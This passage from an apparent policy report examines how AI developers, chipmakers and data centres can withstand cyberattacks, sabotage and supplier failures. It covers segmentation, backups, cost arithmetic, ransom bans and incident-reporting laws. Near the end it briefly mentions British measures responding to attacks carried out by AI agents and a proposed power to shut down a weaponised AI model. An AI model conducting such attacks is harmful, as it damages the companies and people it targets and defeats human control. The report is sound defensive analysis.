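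A developer could therefore meet RAND's levels and still be unprepared for an outage. The levels would not have protected against the drones in the Gulf, and they don't cover the training data that Mercor held. A developer that wants to survive sabotage needs separate targets, such as how many hours of training it can tolerate losing and how soon it must be running again.

### Limiting how far an attack spreads

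Separate networks stop malware in one part of a company from reaching the rest. If a fab has 1,000 tools on one network, a worm may reach all of them. If the fab divides them into 20 groups of 50 with firewalls between them, a worm that can't cross a firewall reaches only the 50 tools in its group.

The firewalls still have to let production data through, and each opening is a possible route for an attacker. Equipment suppliers also want to monitor their machines from outside. Staff add temporary connections and forget to remove them, or join two networks during a move, as CloudNordic did. Separation therefore needs regular testing as well as an initial investment. Even disconnecting a network completely from the internet doesn't guarantee protection, since Stuxnet reached Natanz without an internet connection.

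*Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025) adapts general American security guidance to chip production. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft, which staff of ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron helped write. It divides a chipmaker's systems into production equipment, the fab around it, and office computing. It then sets out which security practices are critical to each of five aims: environmental safety, human safety, production targets, chip quality and the protection of sensitive information.

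Those aims make the profile a useful complement to RAND's levels, because stopped production and ruined wafers count as failures even if nobody steals anything. It also covers the whole company, unlike the SEMI standards for new equipment. But it is voluntary, and the draft warns that it has probably marked too many practices as critical. That would make it harder for a fab manager with a limited budget to decide what to do first.

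The profile is also unfinished. Lynn and colleagues took comments until July 2025, and NIST's project page, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, still listed it as under development in mid-2026.

### Restoring service

A backup has to survive the attack, and the company has to be able to restore it in time. Copying 5 petabytes of training data back over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 46 days. A developer that has to restart within a week needs a faster connection or a second copy stored beside spare machines. Offline copies are cheap to store but slow to restore, so many companies keep a recent copy online and an older one offline.

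Rehearsals reveal such problems before an attack. Staff may discover that the recovery instructions are on an encrypted server, or that the login system has to work before they can restore anything else. But a real rehearsal requires switching systems off, and Lynn and colleagues point out that fabs have very little time for this. Staff can practise on a few spare tools instead, though they will learn less about restarting a whole factory.

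Many manufacturers have not made basic preparations for a cyber incident. In a British survey described in Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, 30 per cent of manufacturers had experienced a cyber incident in their own business or supply chain in the previous year. Only half of those manufacturers had a response plan.

Spare parts matter more after physical damage, because a data centre can't run without transformers and chillers, and replacements may take months to arrive. Several sites can share one set of spares, but it won't be enough if an attack damages all of them at once.

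### When a second copy pays for itself

A protective measure is worth its price, on average, if the yearly chance of an outage times the loss it prevents exceeds its yearly cost. The break-even probability is therefore:

yearly cost ÷ loss prevented

In an invented example, a company keeps all its data in one cloud region. Keeping a copy in a second, distant region would cost $600,000 a year. Losing the first region would cost the company $40 million without the copy and $10 million with it, since moving to the second region takes time and loses the latest changes. The copy would therefore reduce the loss by $30 million.

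$600,000 ÷ $30 million = 0.02, or 2 per cent a year

The copy costs $600,000 a year, so it pays for itself if the company expects to lose the region more often than once in 50 years. It saves an average of $1.5 million a year if the annual risk is 5 per cent, but only $150,000 if the risk is 0.5 per cent.

Nobody can estimate such risks precisely, because there was no record of a military strike on a large cloud provider before March 2026. But managers only have to judge whether the risk is above or below the break-even figure of 2 per cent. A company that could not survive a $40 million loss should buy the copy even if the risk is somewhat lower, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

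### Why suppliers spend too little on resilience

Suppose instead that a hosting company must decide whether to buy the $600,000 copy for all its customers. The copy would still prevent a $30 million loss, but the customers would bear $27 million of it and the host only $3 million. The host's break-even probability is:

$600,000 ÷ $3 million = 20 per cent a year

If the real risk is 5 per cent, the host and its customers together would gain an average of $900,000 a year from the copy, after paying for it. The host alone would lose $450,000, so it has a financial reason not to buy the copy.

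The customers could pay the host to buy better protection, since their share of the expected saving is $1.35 million a year. But each customer may hope that others will pay, and few can check whether a host's backups would survive an attack. A host that charges more for better protection may therefore lose business to a cheaper competitor. Hosts have even less reason to buy protection if their contracts cap what they owe after an outage. Even without a cap, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and CloudNordic's customers could lose far more in total than the company could repay.

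Reputation gives suppliers some reason to spend more on defences, because customers may leave after an outage. That incentive is weaker for a chokepoint such as ASML, whose customers have no other supplier. TSMC has a strong financial reason to avoid outages, but its own losses would not include what a stoppage would cost Nvidia and its customers.

Large buyers can solve part of the problem by demanding tests, access to the results and compensation for late deliveries. Smaller customers are better off keeping their own copies. Regulators can require resilience from suppliers whose failure would harm many others, though they also struggle to tell whether a supplier's backups work or are only well described in its policies.

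### Replacing a lost supplier

Stockpiling cheap parts can prevent expensive stoppages. Honda expected the Nexperia dispute to cut its North American shipments by 110,000 vehicles, at a cost of about $1 billion. If each vehicle needs $10 worth of Nexperia's chips (200 at five cents each), enough chips for all 110,000 would have cost $1.1 million.

This comparison makes the decision look easier than it was, because a car has thousands of different parts and Honda did not know which would run out. A month's stock of everything would tie up a lot of money. A manufacturer can instead stock parts that are cheap, easy to store and available from only one approved supplier. Accelerators fit this description badly because they are expensive, and an unused one loses value as newer models appear.

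A second supplier helps only if it has spare capacity and the buyer has already tested its product. To arrange this, buyers split their orders, which may cost them a volume discount. They also have to share designs with another company, which gives extortionists another place to look for them.

Two suppliers may also fail together. Thapa and colleagues warn that when independent organisations rely on the same AI supply chain, a single compromise can affect them all. A company that uses two cloud providers gains little if one stolen password opens both accounts. Replacing a supplier in a hurry also carries risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that companies looking for new suppliers or places to store data often move faster than their security checks.

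### Do new fabs make chips easier to replace?

Governments have tried to reduce their dependence on Taiwan by subsidising fabs elsewhere. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's site in Arizona. The EU's Chips Act sets a target of a fifth of world production by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors considered this very unlikely and cited a forecast of 11.7 per cent. Japan has helped pay for a TSMC plant and is backing Rapidus, a new company that wants to make 2-nanometre chips.

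A second TSMC fab can make substitution considerably faster if it runs the same manufacturing process, because a customer can move a design there without the long rework that another foundry would require. Processing the wafers still takes around three months.

The new fab abroad also needs spare capacity to make up for lost output in Taiwan. Suppose TSMC makes 900 wafers an hour in Taiwan and 100 abroad, and the foreign fab runs at 95 per cent capacity. If the Taiwanese fabs stop, the foreign one can add about five wafers an hour, which replaces less than 1 per cent of the loss. It still makes its original 100, so buyers are better off than if it didn't exist.

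Companies avoid spare capacity because fabs are expensive. A $20 billion fab that kept a fifth of its capacity free would leave $4 billion of investment idle. Building a new fab after a crisis begins would take too long to help. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024.

| Event | Another TSMC fab abroad | A fab run by Intel, Samsung or Rapidus |
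|---|---|---|
| War or earthquake in Taiwan | Helps | Helps customers whose designs already work there |
| Malware in TSMC's network | Helps if its network is separate | Helps customers whose designs already work there |
| ASML stops supplying parts and service | Little help | Little help |
| Shortage of a shared chemical or metal | Little help | Little help |

New sites may also depend on steps that remain in Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but its chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Nexperia had a similar weakness, since its packaging plants outside China could not quickly take over the work done there.

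Subsidies for new TSMC sites protect mainly against a disaster in one place. A government that wants protection against the failure of TSMC itself has to support a competitor and persuade customers to test designs there before they need to switch. Neither policy does much to protect against a failure at ASML or Zeiss. Over the next few years, larger stocks of spare parts and more packaging capacity could well provide more protection for the same money than another fab.

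### Reducing the attacker's gain

A thief has less to sell if a supplier holds less of other companies' data. Customers can limit what they share, and the supplier can delete old files. Strong encryption makes copied files useless if the keys are stored elsewhere. These steps take staff time and can slow down joint work, but they are among the few that help after an attacker has got in.

Governments can also try to cut off ransom money. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies to pay ransoms. In January 2025 the British government proposed banning payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, and requiring other companies to tell the authorities before paying. Nearly three-quarters of consultation respondents supported the ban, and in July 2025 the government said it would go ahead. The ban does not appear to have become law by late 2026. Australia chose a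 milder rule, and since May 2025 has required larger businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours.

The argument for a ban is that each payment helps the victim but finances attacks on others. Gangs in Coveware's cases took in about $357,000 per attack in the second quarter of 2026. If a ban lowered the share of victims who pay from 19 to 5 per cent and the average payment stayed at $1.88 million, they would receive:

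0.05 × $1.88 million = $94,000 per attack

A gang that spends $100,000 on each attack would then lose money. A ban also strengthens a victim's position in negotiations, because a company can refuse more convincingly when paying would be illegal.

Opponents point out that a ban on ransom payments punishes companies that have no other way to recover. A firm without usable backups may have to close, and a hospital may have to turn patients away. Some victims would pay secretly and avoid the police, who would then learn less about the gangs. A partial ban may push attackers towards companies it does not cover. A ban also does nothing about saboteurs or hostile states, who may not want money.

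There is little evidence on whether banning ransom payments deters attacks. Florida's ban did not stop a gang from attacking the state's health department in 2024 and publishing its data, but one attack doesn't show how many others the ban prevented. A gang that attacks worldwide may not know the law in each place, so a national ban would be a better test.

The case for banning ransom payments is strongest when the payment buys only a promise to delete stolen data, because victims get so little in return. It is weaker when the payment buys a decryption key, which can save a company. Gangs might also doubt that a government would enforce a ban on a chokepoint company. If a month-long stoppage at a major chipmaker threatened much of the electronics industry, the government would be under great pressure to make an exception. Requiring such companies to keep tested backups would let them recover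 from most encryption attacks without paying.

### Reporting rules and duties for data centres

A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the requirement has not yet taken effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

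The rule would apply to outages and tampering as well as theft. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists substantial loss of availability and significant operational disruption among the triggers, and gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. An attack like the one on MKS Instruments would very probably qualify. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is important to investors.

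The EU's NIS2 directive requires a warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It covers cloud providers, data centres and larger makers of electronics and machinery. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, but many were late.

Britain plans similar deadlines in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in late October 2026. The bill would regulate data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A megawatt can power about 1,000 servers that use a kilowatt each, so the rules would cover far more than the largest sites but might miss a host as small as CloudNordic.

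Fines could reach £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Later regulations might also require companies to check their suppliers and plan for outages, which would address underinvestment more directly than reporting does. In August 2026 the government also considered powers to stop essential services buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

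The British government has also responded to attacks by AI agents with an amendment of 19 October that would help it find out how such incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government resisted another proposal for a power to shut down an AI model that malfunctions or becomes a weapon.

Singapore has gone further on data centres. In October 2026 it passed a law that will require about two-thirds of its 70 data centres to have a licence (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The regulator can fine an operator up to 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore.

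Incident reporting may protect later victims, though it can't restart a factory. The intruder at Mercor was active from 24 to 30 March. Under the planned American rule, another company that discovered the malicious LiteLLM code on 24 March would have had to report it by 27 March, and a quick public warning could have shortened the intrusion at Mercor. Reports would also give governments a more accurate count of ransom payments than current estimates do. But American law keeps the reports largely confidential, so a chipmaker that wants to know about incidents at a parts supplier still has to require notice in its contract.
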